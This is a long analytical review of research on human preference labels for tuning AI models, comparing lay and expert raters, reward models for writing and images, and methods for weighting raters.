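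Zhu and colleagues also used a version of the Bradley–Terry formula to train a small model on the designers' own labels, pooled from five designers per panel. Despite the pooling, it reached 61%, about the same as a single designer. It scored only 65% on pairs where all five designers agreed. Those pairs had no minority for pooling to override, so most of these errors more likely came from the model's weakness than from pooling.

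The researchers' test for factions among the designers would miss a split into two camps. They argue that if factions existed, majority votes would often form cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Cycles appeared for 6% to 15% of prompts, compared with 21% expected from random rankings, so they say their data rule out factions. But if five judges split into two camps, the larger camp would win every vote, and its ranking would contain no cycles. An acquired taste could easily divide judges this way.

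*Beyond Correctness* (2026), by ByteDance Seed and the research group M-A-P, reports similarly low scores for writing. Its test set, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,800 pairs of machine-written texts in English and Chinese, including fiction, poetry and advertisements. Eleven annotators with eight hours of training scored the texts from 0 to 3, where 3 meant creative work fit to publish. The researchers screened out texts with serious errors and kept a pair only if at least two of three annotators agreed on which text was better.

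Four standard reward models, which output only a score, chose the annotators' favourite 52.7% of the time on average. Fourteen general language models averaged 53.9%. But a reward model that writes out its reasoning before choosing reached 81.8% in English and 73.3% in Chinese.

*Beyond Correctness* attributes this success to the reasoning. Reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because two other reward models that reason first scored only 57% and 63% in English, and reasoning made LitBench's judge of Reddit stories less accurate. The models probably also differ in their training data. Still, the best result shows that the annotators' taste was regular enough for a model to predict.

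The 52.7% average is weak evidence about pooling for other reasons too. One of the four standard models is Nvidia's AceMath, which is meant to grade mathematics. Its English scores match another model's in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. A third standard model chose correctly in 72% of the English poetry pairs, but the poetry percentages are consistent with only 25 English pairs and 11 Chinese ones.

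### Pictures the prompt asked for

Image reward models can also give a picture a lower score for the unusual look that the user requested. In *Position* (2025; revised version presented at ICML 2026), Guo, Qian and colleagues tested this with 300 ordinary captions. A language model rewrote each caption to ask for departures from conventional beauty, such as blur, clashing colours or a bleak mood. An image generator made one picture from the original caption and one from the rewritten prompt. The researchers then had several reward models score both pictures against the rewritten prompt and recorded which picture scored higher.

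A separate language model decided which picture fitted the prompt better, and its verdicts agreed well with people's (kappa = 0.80).

| Model | Chose the picture that fitted the prompt |
| --- | --- |
| BLIP (no preference training) | 96.5% |
| CLIP (no preference training) | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| MPS | 70.6% |
| HPSv2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

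Developers built several of the reward models from BLIP and CLIP, which only match pictures with text. The high scores of BLIP and CLIP suggest that the prompts were not too hard to understand. HPSv2.1 is based on CLIP, so its preference training probably made it worse at this task.

HPSv3 gave especially low scores to unhappy faces. Guo and colleagues edited pictures of happy people to make them look angry, afraid or sad, and report that HPSv3 scored the happy face higher 81% of the time when the prompt asked for anger. It also scored real photographs with deliberate blur, grain or odd exposure lower than clean, computer-generated pictures of the same subjects, even though the prompt asked for the unusual style. Across 2,928 photographs, the gap averaged 5.9 points on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 15.

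Munch's *The Scream* scored 5.23, while typical polished AI images score 10 to 15. About 10,000 other paintings averaged 5.86, so we can infer little about Munch in particular from the low score.

Guo and colleagues argue that these models serve an imaginary average person, and they cite a similar complaint from Krea. But their own results suggest that pooling is an incomplete explanation. PickScore also started from CLIP and learned from many people's labels, yet it chose correctly 85% of the time.

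HPSv3's label selection may matter more. Prospective annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time, so HPSv3 did not simply learn untrained taste. Its developers then kept only pairs on which confidence in the annotators' agreement was above 95%. This filter would exclude a pair with a 58–42 split, like the two poems, from the reward model's training data. It removes a minority's judgment before the majority can outvote it, and the model learns nothing about work that divides people.

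Tuning an image generator on such scores can make it fail to follow prompts. Guo and colleagues compared Flux Dev with DanceFlux, a version tuned on HPSv2.1's scores and on CLIP's ratings of how well each picture matched its prompt. About 64% of the time, DanceFlux's picture for the unconventional prompt matched that prompt no better than its picture for the ordinary caption did. When prompted for angry faces, DanceFlux scored 0.27 on a measure of how angry they looked, against 0.51 for Flux Dev, but it did better at happy faces. The comparison is good evidence that the extra tuning did harm, but it doesn't show whose labels were responsible. By contrast, a version of Stable Diffusion tuned on PickScore followed the unconventional prompts about as often as the original did.

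### Isolating the effect of pooling

To isolate the effect of pooling, researchers have to keep the outputs and the learning method the same and change only whether the model is given information about who is judging. This is easy to do in a simulation. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) divides 60 simulated raters into three equal groups that prefer concise, detailed or technical answers. But the researchers chose how strongly the groups disagree, so the simulation can't show how much real people's tastes conflict.

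In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much users could lose, in the worst case, when their labels are pooled. They describe the pooled reward model as fitting a "mythical user" whose tastes best explain everyone's labels. They measure the loss as distortion, the best average enjoyment that any single policy could give users divided by the average enjoyment the trained model gives them, so a distortion of 1 means no loss.

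Suppose enjoyment runs from 0 to 1, and a rater who fully enjoys one poem and gets nothing from another picks the first 99% of the time. If each user gives only one label, the formula in Gölz and colleagues' paper implies that no training method can guarantee users more than about 43% of the enjoyment they could have had (a worst-case distortion of at least 2.3). The worst case for standard RLHF is at least roughly twice as bad, and it is worse still when developers keep the tuned model close to the original. Real groups of users may be far from these worst cases.

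Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measured the loss using ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people in the Great American Coffee Taste Test. They generated one choice between two coffees from each person's ratings, then trained a system on those choices to decide how often to serve each coffee. One version learned a single mix for everyone. Another also used information about which groups each drinker belonged to, based on age, gender, coffee expertise, having children and working from home.

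The single mix was almost perfect for the sample as a whole, with a distortion of 1.005. For whichever group did worst, distortion averaged 1.28, compared with 1.08 when the system knew the groups and 1.12 when all four coffees were served equally often, without training. Learning from everyone's choices therefore left the worst-served group worse off than learning nothing, and the average for the whole sample did not show this. Letting the system move further from an equal mix improved the result for the sample as a whole but worsened it for several groups, much as strong tuning helps the lay majority and hurts the trained judges in the poem example.

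Brodkey and colleagues call the study exploratory. They had looked at the data beforehand and chose some groups because their tastes differed from the majority's, so the loss for a typical group would probably be smaller. Choosing among four coffees is also much simpler than writing a poem.

People aged 45 and over, women, and the 815 people who rated their own coffee expertise at 4 or lower gained most when the system had information about the drinker. The self-described novices made up about a quarter of the sample and tended to have opposite preferences to everyone else, so they were the minority that lost out when the labels were pooled.

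## Can one model satisfy lay and expert readers?

Pooling lay and expert labels hurts whichever group is smaller when every available output pleases one group at the other's expense. A drinker who dislikes all four coffees in a taste test has no other option, but a model can write something new that lay and expert readers might both prefer to the existing outputs.

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested this with literary prose. They gave trained and general readers the same texts, which some earlier studies of lay readers and critics had not done. The trained readers were 28 writers, nearly all students or graduates of leading American MFA programmes. The 516 general readers had college degrees, came from the US or UK, and signed up through Prolific.

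### Fifty authors and two groups of readers

Five doctoral students in English chose 50 admired authors, from Virginia Woolf to Sally Rooney, and prepared an assignment for each. Each assignment contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a summary of another passage by the author. Three of the 28 writers were then given each assignment and wrote their own version of the summarized passage, in up to 450 words, imitating the author.

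The researchers prompted three chatbots, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with the same assignments. All three date from 2024 and newer models have surpassed them, so the results are weak evidence of how well today's chatbots write from a prompt. The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors. Each copy wrote one excerpt, which was compared with the same three human excerpts.

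Three trained readers and about 20 general readers judged each pair of human and AI texts without knowing which was which. The writers never judged their own work. In one task, readers chose the better-written excerpt. In the other, they also saw the author's original passage and chose the excerpt closer to it in style.

| AI text and question | Trained readers chose the AI | Odds ratio | General readers chose the AI | Odds ratio |
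| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prompted, quality | 27% | 0.13 | 57% | 1.82 |
| Prompted, style | 29% | 0.16 | 51% | 1.06 |
| Fine-tuned, quality | 58% | 1.87 | 70% | 5.42 |
| Fine-tuned, style | 74% | 8.16 | 80% | 16.65 |

The odds ratios make these preferences look larger than they are. Trained readers chose the fine-tuned texts for quality 58% of the time, so the odds were 1.37 for the AI text and 1/1.37 for the human text. The odds ratio is the first divided by the second, which squares the odds and gives 1.87. Chakrabarty and colleagues describe the trained readers' preference for human writing over prompted AI as six- to eight-fold, but these readers chose the human text only about two and a half times as often as the AI text.

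### Labels on the prompted texts

The general readers' preference was slight, at 57%, and they barely agreed with one another. Their kappa for the quality of the prompted texts was 0.08, compared with 0.41 among trained readers. For style, the kappas were 0.10 and 0.58. Two general readers who judged the quality of the same pair made the same choice about 55% of the time, compared with about 77% for two trained readers.

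Varied personal tastes are a more likely cause of such low agreement than careless reading, because the researchers excluded people who spent less than 30 seconds on a comparison or had an AI write their explanations. Despite the low agreement, people leaned slightly towards the AI across 2,850 judgments.

Tuning a model on these labels would have rewarded prose that trained readers rejected. With β at 10, as in the example of the two poems, a 57–43 split would make the model write like the chatbots about 20 times as often as it wrote like the human writers. Pooling everyone's labels would not have helped, because most came from general readers. The AI would still have won 53% of the quality judgments, and trained readers would have needed to cast about a quarter of the votes to reverse the result.

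The groups also disagreed about which chatbot wrote best. Trained readers chose Claude's excerpts over the human ones 43% of the time, but GPT-4o's and Gemini's only 19% of the time. Among general readers, GPT-4o won 62% of its comparisons, Claude 60% and Gemini 50%. A developer relying on general readers would have thought GPT-4o and Claude about equally good.

The question may have favoured smooth prose, because it asked readers which text was better written, considering coherence, fluency and effectiveness, and not which one they enjoyed. Still, the result is similar to that of a blind *New York Times* quiz from March 2026, which Chakrabarty and colleagues cite. In that quiz, 54% of more than 86,000 readers preferred the AI's passages. People who choose to take a newspaper quiz about AI are not a representative sample either.

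### How much clichés explain

In their explanations, trained readers often complained about overwritten figures of speech. One assignment, in the style of the satirical novelist Tony Tulathimutte, concerns a man who comes out by email and is a little disappointed by how calmly everyone takes it. The prompted GPT-4o's version compares the weeks that follow to an overcooked spaghetti noodle. All three trained readers preferred the human version, and two of them singled out that comparison. The fine-tuned GPT-4o's version, which calls the friendly replies a "turbocharged Like button", won all three trained readers' votes against the same human text.

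The researchers measured clichés by having a version of Claude list them in each excerpt. Two of the researchers checked the list separately, and a phrase counted only if both accepted it. They also ran the excerpts through Pangram, an AI-writing detector, which flagged 97% of the prompted excerpts and 3% (one of 30) of the fine-tuned ones.

In the prompted comparisons, trained readers tended to reject texts with high Pangram scores, and cliché density accounted for 16.4% of this effect. After fine-tuning, it accounted for 1.3%, which is indistinguishable from zero. Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning won over trained readers by removing quirks such as clichés.

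Clichés are probably part of the explanation, but the statistics support a weaker conclusion. Pangram gave most human texts a score near 0 and most prompted AI texts a score near 1, so a high score indicated little more than AI authorship. High scores and AI authorship had the same effect on quality judgments, an odds ratio of 0.13. Clichés therefore explain about a sixth of the trained readers' dislike of prompted AI prose, and the three textual features the researchers examined, including clichés, explain about a quarter in total. The 1.3% figure is even less informative because, with one flagged excerpt, there was hardly any effect left to explain.

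A more direct test would be to remove the clichés from the prompted excerpts and show the edited excerpts to trained readers again. If the AI still lost 73% of the time, the readers must have been objecting mainly to something other than the clichés.

### Learning from admired books

The prose that both groups favoured came from training on books, not from anyone's preference labels. The researchers bought the 30 authors' works as ebooks, cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe what happens in each passage. They then trained the model to write the passage from the description. Each word adds a penalty:

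penalty = −log P(author's next word, given the description and the words so far)

Reducing the total penalty makes the author's actual choices more probable. The researchers left out the passage that readers would see in the experiment, so the model could not learn to repeat it.

This method gives a model much more information than labels do. A label records one choice between two texts, while a 400-word passage records 400 choices by its author. Raters can also only compare texts that have already been written. Suppose a chatbot writes in a restrained, cliché-free style once in a million attempts. If 80% of raters preferred that style, tuning with β at 10 would raise it to about half of the chatbot's output. But a sample of 20,000 outputs would have only a 2% chance of containing an example, so the raters would probably never see one.

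Nobody tuned a model on labels, so the experiment does not show that they would have failed. Labels from trained readers might have removed many of the clichés too. Training on the books may also have partly reversed earlier tuning, since Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's safe, polite voice to guardrails that OpenAI added after its initial training. Giving the same assignments to a model without that later training would help test this.

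Expert judgment still influenced the result, because the doctoral students chose the 50 authors, about two-thirds of whom have won a major prize. A model trained on books that critics dislike might have pleased general readers just as much but expert readers much less.

General readers' response to the fine-tuned texts is evidence that they don't only want easy prose. Marilynne Robinson writes long, meditative sentences, yet readers thought the AI's imitation of her was better written than the human ones in 66 of 72 judgments. Trained readers made nine of the 72, so even if all nine favoured the AI, general readers chose it at least 57 times out of 63. The human imitations may have been weak, though. A companion paper on the same experiment, Chakrabarty and Dhillon's *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), prints one of those of Robinson, and it is loose and repetitive.

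General readers did not always share the trained readers' preference for difficult work. One found the fine-tuned model's Tulathimutte excerpt hard to grasp, had to reread it, and praised the human version for its simple language.

Fine-tuning on an author's books cost a median of $81, including the generation of 100,000 words, and worked about as well for authors with small bodies of work as for prolific ones. Legal costs could be higher, since Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that copying authors' books to train a model to imitate them should not count as fair use under American copyright law.

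### Thirty models with one style each

The experiment produced 30 models, each imitating a single author, rather than one model that satisfies everybody. A developer would still have to decide which author's style a user gets by default. The gap between lay and trained readers on quality narrowed from 30 percentage points to 12 but did not close, and trained readers preferred the human text in 42% of their judgments.

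In the larger sample, a difference between the groups remains after fine-tuning. The companion paper found no significant difference, but it used only 131 general readers. It also reports majority verdicts, which overstate how much the readers agreed. For example, trained readers preferred the human text in 73% of individual judgments on the prompted pairs, but their majority preferred it in 82.7% of the pairs.

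The trained readers' 58% preference for the fine-tuned texts is uncertain. The published margin of error, 52% to 64%, accounts for each reader's habits but not for the tendency of the three readers who judged the same pair to agree. They agreed more about quality than before, with a kappa of 0.67, although their kappa for style fell to 0.54. Accounting for that agreement widens the margin to about 9 points in either direction, which includes an even split. A safer conclusion is that trained readers judged the fine-tuned AI to be about as good as the trained imitators. The general readers' 70% preference is more certain, even though their agreement was still low, with kappas of 0.12 for quality and 0.26 for style.

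All these figures depend on 30 AI excerpts. The researchers generated a new excerpt if the first left out required content or copied the author's words, then had GPT-4o correct errors and awkward constructions. The human writers' excerpts didn't get this editing, and one misspells "fantasizing". Some general readers may therefore have preferred the AI excerpts because they had fewer errors.

The human writers were also imitating other authors, and Chakrabarty and Dhillon acknowledge that the writers may not be especially good at imitation. The study did not compare the AI's writing with the admired authors' own work, because readers could have recognised the originals or found them online. A 450-word passage can show a writer's command of sentences and voice but not whether a plot is coherent or a character develops, so a reader might prefer the AI's passage and still give up on a novel it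 wrote.

### Writers who learned what they had chosen

A few weeks after the judging, Chakrabarty and Dhillon interviewed 21 of the 28 writers. Before the interview, each writer received 15 pairs of excerpts with the judges' explanations, including ten in which a judge had preferred the AI's text to the writer's own and five in which the writer had preferred the AI's text to another writer's.

Many of the writers were shaken. One said they felt "pretty horrified" at having failed to recognise AI writing. Another went back to their own work and asked, "What's the thing that is mine alone?" A third began to doubt their grasp of language. But they were reacting to 15 pairs, all of which the AI had won. Their actual record was much better and included rejecting most of the prompted texts.

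More worryingly, one writer admitted that they had been looking "primarily for just readability" and might have chosen easier texts over more original ones. Another said that first impressions often take over with short pieces that lack context. Trained readers can evidently fall back on general readers' standards, and a developer who pays them to judge many short excerpts may encourage this.

General and trained readers usually explained their choices differently. General readers tended to say that a text flowed well or was easier to follow. Trained readers wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79) and more often quoted lines or discussed the narrator's point of view. They also frequently criticised a text for spelling out what it could have implied.

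That criticism may reflect sharper perception, but it also matches "show, don't tell", a traditional slogan of creative-writing programmes. One writer compared the sameness of AI prose to that encouraged by American MFA programmes. The same 28 people wrote and judged the human excerpts, so some of their early preference for human writing could have been a preference for prose that followed the rules they had all learned. They did not simply favour one another's work, since they later voted for the fine-tuned AI. But the AI may have learned the same rules from the books, as many of the 30 authors have MFAs.

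After learning what they had chosen, several writers said that the value of writing lies in the process, the intention or the human experience behind it. If so, blind preference labels cannot measure that value, because the rater sees only the words. The writers may have thought carefully about this view, but they also have an interest in holding it because they hope to make a living from writing.

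### Predicting a crowd's favourite captions

Preference labels work better when the aim is to predict one audience's taste. In *The New Yorker*'s weekly caption contest, readers submit captions for a cartoon, usually more than 6,000, and other readers rate them as funny, somewhat funny or unfunny. In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 5,580 pairs of captions from 279 contests to pick the caption in each pair that the crowd had ranked higher. They then tested it on 100 other contests.

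Five experts, including cartoonists and editors, judged captions for 50 of the test cartoons. The best of them was Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who created the contest.

| Judge | Top caption against one ranked about 1,000th | Caption ranked in the 30s against one ranked in the low 300s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 67.3% | 53.9% |
| GPT-4o, tuned on the crowd's rankings | 82.4% | 63.2% |
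| Experts, average | 78% | 61.6% |
| Experts, majority vote | 84% | 66% |
| Best expert | 85.3% | 68% |

At one point the paper puts the experts' accuracy at 90%, but its tables give 84% for their majority vote. By either figure, the tuned model came close to the experts on captions far apart in rank. The model and the experts both did much worse when the captions were closer in rank.

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the crowd. The experts were told to pick the funnier caption, not to guess which one the crowd had liked, so preferring a caption that the crowd had ranked low counted as an error. The 84% therefore measures how much the experts' taste overlaps with the crowd's, not how good they are at judging humour. People who rate captions for *The New Yorker* presumably already like its style of joke, so the overlap might be smaller with the general public.

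Zhou and colleagues did not report how often the tuned model agreed with the experts. If the model and the expert majority had judged the same widely separated pairs, their scores would be consistent with agreement on 66% to 98% of those pairs. The study therefore shows that a model can learn a crowd's taste in captions, but not that the same model would satisfy experts.

The study shows that labels can teach a model things about an audience that a description does not. It also tested GPT-4o with instructions to judge as a particular kind of person, such as a lawyer in her fifties who grew up reading the magazine. The best of these instructions raised its accuracy from 73.5% to 76.5% on 200 pairs, a gain that could easily be chance.

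The caption model only chooses between jokes that people have written, whereas the models trained on novels wrote their own prose. A developer could combine the methods by training a model on admired books and then using readers' labels to choose among its drafts. Using general readers' labels to choose among the prompted chatbots' excerpts would have favored prose that trained readers disliked. For the fine-tuned excerpts, both groups tended to have the same preference, so the choice of raters would matter less at first. But neither study tested continued tuning on those labels, and general readers' mild liking for the chatbots' prose could gradually bring the clichés back.

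## Choosing and weighting the raters

A developer who wants to keep tuning a model after training it on admired books has to decide whose labels to use, and that depends on what the labels are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for raters. They can extend the developer's judgment to cases the developer has no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community prefers. Or they can have authority, as a representative sample of the public whose decision counts because of who made it.

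OpenAI's researchers gave raters the first role when they tuned InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, in 2022. They wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Krea's in-house raters had a similar role. Screening for agreement would be self-defeating if the raters were meant to represent the public, because it removes people for having different opinions.

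Coyne leaves questions of tone to the developers because no tone is objectively correct and a company has some right to its own style. Poems are harder to classify. Hume would treat a trained judge's label as evidence about the poem, while a defender of ordinary users would treat a lay rater's label as evidence about what users like.

Developers who don't tell raters whose taste to report may get a mixture. A rater told to pick the "better" poem could report her own taste, the company's taste or what she thinks educated people admire. Two raters with identical tastes can therefore disagree, and Coyne suspects that vague instructions explain some of the low agreement among raters.

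### What each option assumes and costs

| Option | Assumption | Main cost | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hire trained judges | Training sharpened their perception, or users want their taste | Higher pay, fewer candidates | Judges share a school's habits |
| Give lay raters more time or instruction | They rushed or misread | More paid minutes per label | They learn which answer sounds educated |
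| Train a reward model for each community | Raters and users fall into known groups | More labels and computing | Small groups get unreliable models |
| Weight raters by estimated reliability | Each pair has one true winner | Several labels per pair | The method discounts a minority with a shared taste |
| Weight raters by group | The developer knows whose judgment should count more | Very little | The weights reflect the developer's own taste |

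If an expert's label costs six times as much as a lay rater's, replacing 40% of the lay labels with expert ones triples the total cost. Counting each expert label several times is cheaper. In the earlier pool of 80% lay raters and 20% trained judges, counting the judges' labels three times has the same effect as raising their share to 43%, which is enough for the difficult poem to win. But this also triples the weight of each judge's mistakes, and the developer has to justify the weight chosen.

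Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes the choice of raters explicit. As Coyne describes it, a system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label something new. The developer then specifies a jury, such as half poets and half general readers, and the system predicts its verdict. Other people can see which jury the developer chose, though the method doesn't determine which jury is right.

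A developer can test extra time or instruction on a few hundred pairs first. If five minutes per comparison produces nearly the same labels as one minute, the extra time is hardly worth paying for.

Separate reward models help most when groups really want different things. In the two-poem example, a single model that writes each poem half the time gives both lay raters and trained judges a 50% chance of getting the poem they would choose. Any other mix makes one group worse off, so a developer who wanted to protect the worst-off group would choose the even split. With one model for each group, the chance would rise to 70% for lay raters and 90% for trained judges.

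The developer then needs to know which model a user wants and to have enough labels for each model. Splitting 10,000 labels evenly among five communities makes the random error in each community's results about 2.2 times as large as in the full set. *Hidden Consensus* also warns that methods designed for diverse raters can still produce a single answer if developers reduce the acceptable alternatives to one target.

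### When agreement counts as reliability

The usual way to estimate raters' reliability comes from medicine. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, estimated how often each observer made mistakes in patients' records when nobody knew the true answers. Their method estimates the true answers from everyone's labels, then estimates each observer's error rate by comparing their labels with those answers. It repeats both steps, giving more weight to observers who seem more accurate, until the estimates settle.

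This works well when a true answer exists and mistakes are scattered. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulates five expert and seven mediocre annotators, with three labels for each product. Majority voting recovered the right category 85.4% of the time, and the Dawid–Skene method 88.7%. The experts were a minority, but they often agreed because they were often right, while the others presumably made different mistakes.

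Lay raters who share a taste disagree with trained judges in a consistent direction. Suppose eight lay raters and two trained judges compare many pairs of poems. In half the pairs, one poem is a botched copy of the other, and each rater picks the intact version 90% of the time. In the other half, one poem is easy and the other is difficult. Lay raters pick the easy one 90% of the time, and trained judges pick the difficult one just as often.

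The method's first estimate of the true answers will nearly always match the lay raters' preference, because there are eight of them. A trained judge agrees with those answers in 90% of the first half and 10% of the second, or 50% overall. The method therefore rates the judge as no more accurate than a coin toss, although the judge was as consistent as everyone else.

With two possible answers and an estimated accuracy of a, each vote for a poem multiplies the odds that it is the true winner by:

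a/(1 − a)

A lay rater's vote multiplies the odds by 9, while a trained judge's vote multiplies them by 1 and so has no effect. If the lay raters split 5–3 for the easy poem and both judges choose the difficult one, a simple vote is tied, but the Dawid–Skene method gives the easy poem a 99% chance of being the true winner.

If 60% of the pairs set an easy poem against a difficult one, the judges' estimated accuracy falls further, to 42%, and their votes for a poem count slightly against it. The method relies on agreement between annotators, which *A General Model for Aggregating Annotations* (2023) calls "a popularity contest for labels", so with eight trained judges and two lay raters it would discount the lay raters instead.

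Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) apply the method to preference tuning in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. They assume that each comparison has a "latent true preference", though they say this is a statistical summary and doesn't force a single correct answer. They drop pairs that the method classes as ties and give less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagree. With their scaling setting at 1, a 3–2 split among equally reliable annotators counts about 58% as much as a unanimous vote.

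On one dataset, this raised a small model's win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 43.7% to 46.6%. The share of pairs classed as ties rose from 12% to 29%. Dropping these pairs makes sense if the annotators were careless or the responses were about equally good. But if trained and untrained readers disagree about difficult poems, those poems could largely disappear from the training data. The annotators were judging helpfulness, and Arena-Hard consists of challenging user requests, so the higher win rate provides little evidence about taste.

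A developer can avoid this problem by checking whether each rater's own choices are consistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) proposes giving more weight to people who make the same choice on another day, with the question reworded, or with the outputs in a different order. A trained judge with an unpopular taste could easily be this consistent. *GPM* (2020) similarly treats serious annotators who disagree with the consensus as divergent rather than unreliable.

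But consistency only rules out guessing, and a rater who always picks the shorter poem would pass too.

### The surprisingly popular rule

Prelec, Seung and McCoy (2017), in *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem*, found a way for an informed minority's answer to win without anyone knowing in advance who is in that minority. They ask people for an answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choose the answer that gets more votes than predicted.

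Their main example is whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it is a large, famous city in the state. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg say no, but many of them expect to be outnumbered. Both groups therefore predict a lot of yes votes. Fewer people vote yes than predicted, so "no", the correct answer, is surprisingly popular.

The theory behind the rule involves two possible worlds. Suppose 60% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were not the capital, and 90% would if it were. People know these percentages but not which world they live in, so they predict a figure between 60% and 90%. If 60% actually say yes, then yes is less popular than predicted and no is more popular.

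Now suppose 35% of raters choose poem B and 65% choose poem A. Those who chose A expect 13% to choose B, and those who chose B expect 33%. The average prediction is 20%. B's share is 15 percentage points higher than predicted, so the rule picks B, although A has nearly twice as many votes.

Across 490 questions on subjects including state capitals, general knowledge and skin lesions, the rule made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting. The test closest to taste involved 90 twentieth-century artworks. Twenty art professionals, mostly gallery managers, and 20 graduate students who had taken no art courses guessed each work's market price and predicted how many others would price it above $30,000.

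Both groups guessed too low. For a $100,000 work, the average professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority vote of the professionals had only a 10% chance. Prelec and colleagues explain that everyone knows expensive art is rare, and a vote counts this shared knowledge once for each voter. The "surprisingly popular" rule corrected for this by classifying a work as expensive even if only about 25% of people said it was.

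### Where there is no fact to recover

There may be no fact about which of two poems is better, as there is about the price of a painting. Prelec and colleagues suggest using the rule for panel decisions about artistic merit, but their experiment didn't test that use. They asked participants to give each artwork a thumbs up or thumbs down and to predict other people's responses, but left those answers out of the paper.

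If the raters are reporting what they like, a surprisingly popular poem is only one that more people like than the raters expected. Suppose they had expected 45% to choose B, perhaps because they overestimate how many people enjoy difficult poetry. With the same 35% of votes, B would be less popular than expected and the rule would pick A, even though the raters enjoy both poems as much as before.

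Prelec told MIT's news office that "people who expect to be in the minority deserve some extra attention". In the Philadelphia example, they deserve it because they know something the majority doesn't. But someone who likes an unusual poem may expect to be in the minority without knowing anything the majority doesn't.

The rule could still help with questions about a poem that have an answer, such as which of two versions has a spoiled line or whether the narrator is lying. Lay raters may all assume that a confusing poem is probably nonsense, which is like the shared assumption that most art is cheap. The rule might correct for their assumption when a few readers have worked out what the poem means. A developer could also ask raters which poem a named group of poetry editors chose.

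Even then, people need some idea of what others think. If they can't predict the vote and all guess 50–50, the rule gives the same result as a majority vote. Ranking many outputs is harder, because even four poems have 24 possible orders. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) uses partial votes and predictions to extend the rule to rankings, but still assumes that a true ranking exists.

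### What written criteria can capture

Developers can avoid paying raters for every comparison by writing a rubric, a list of criteria that a language model uses to grade outputs. A rubric can replace the raters only if it captures what they value.

Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, tested this with 317 million judgments on 2.8 million texts in seven fields, including fiction, humour, journalism and mathematics. They collected decisions that people had already made instead of recruiting raters. They divided these decisions into gatekeepers' verdicts (such as book deals), expert selections (such as magazine picks and awards) and community votes (such as Reddit upvotes).

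For each of 42 prediction tasks, they compared a system that used only explicit criteria with a full system that also learned directly from the texts and judgments. Some criteria were computer programs, and others were written descriptions that a language model applied. The researchers measured each system's AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen favoured text above a randomly chosen text that people did not favour. Guessing gives 0.5. The share of predictable preference that the criteria capture is:

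share = (AUC with criteria − 0.5)/(AUC of the full system − 0.5)

For Reddit votes on stories, the criteria had an AUC of 0.665 and the full system 0.792, so the criteria captured 57% of what was predictable. For best-of lists chosen by experts, the criteria did as well as the full system. Across the fields, expert selections were the easiest to capture in criteria and community votes were the hardest. The differences were smaller for academic papers, where the criteria captured 64% of what was predictable about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations.

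These figures don't show that a rubric can replace an expert panel. If both systems had an AUC of 0.60, the criteria would capture 100% of the predictable preference and still put two texts in the wrong order 40% of the time. Expert selections also tended to be the hardest to predict overall, so a rubric may capture nearly everything a model can learn about experts' choices and still miss much of what the experts see.

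Spangher and colleagues count citations as community votes, but the people who cite academic papers are mostly researchers, so the comparison isn't simply between trained and lay judges. They found that criteria tended to capture less of a decision when more people took part in it. Votes may be hard to describe because they combine many people's reasons, whether or not those people are trained.

Still, the results suggest that developers would lose less by writing a rubric for an expert panel's choices than for a crowd's votes. They would also need to be careful when tuning a model to satisfy that rubric. Spangher and colleagues used both the written criteria and the full system to rank stories written by language models. The criteria favoured escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full system gave more weight to rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. On average, the full system's top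 story ranked higher under the criteria than the criteria's top story did under the full system. A model tuned on the criteria might therefore lose qualities that nobody had managed to write down.

No people judged these generated stories, so the full system could be wrong about them. Some evidence from stories that people wrote supports it. When the full system and the criteria picked different stories, Reddit users had favoured the full system's pick 1.5 times as often as the criteria's pick.

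A rubric is probably safer as a way to find known faults, such as a contradictory plot, than as a target for tuning. People would need to review some of the highest-scoring outputs, since those scores may come from a model that has learned to satisfy the criteria without writing well. Spangher and colleagues suggest keeping people involved in the judgment when criteria capture a task poorly.

The study's criteria came from automated searches and existing written guidance, and no expert wrote a rubric for it. Experts might write better ones, but evidence from another field suggests that they struggle to describe their own standards.

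### Experts who change their minds

Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026), in *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, tried to make a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, imitate nine experts who had scored business proposals. The experts, who worked in IT or language-processing research, scored the proposals on qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness, then filled in a questionnaire about their backgrounds and criteria.

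Some experts were much harder to imitate than others. Without any information about an expert, the model gave exactly the same score as one expert 34% of the time and as another 2% of the time. The researchers then edited the model to reflect each expert's background. Adding the expert's stated criteria made the model less accurate for seven of the nine experts and more accurate for one, and made no difference for the last.

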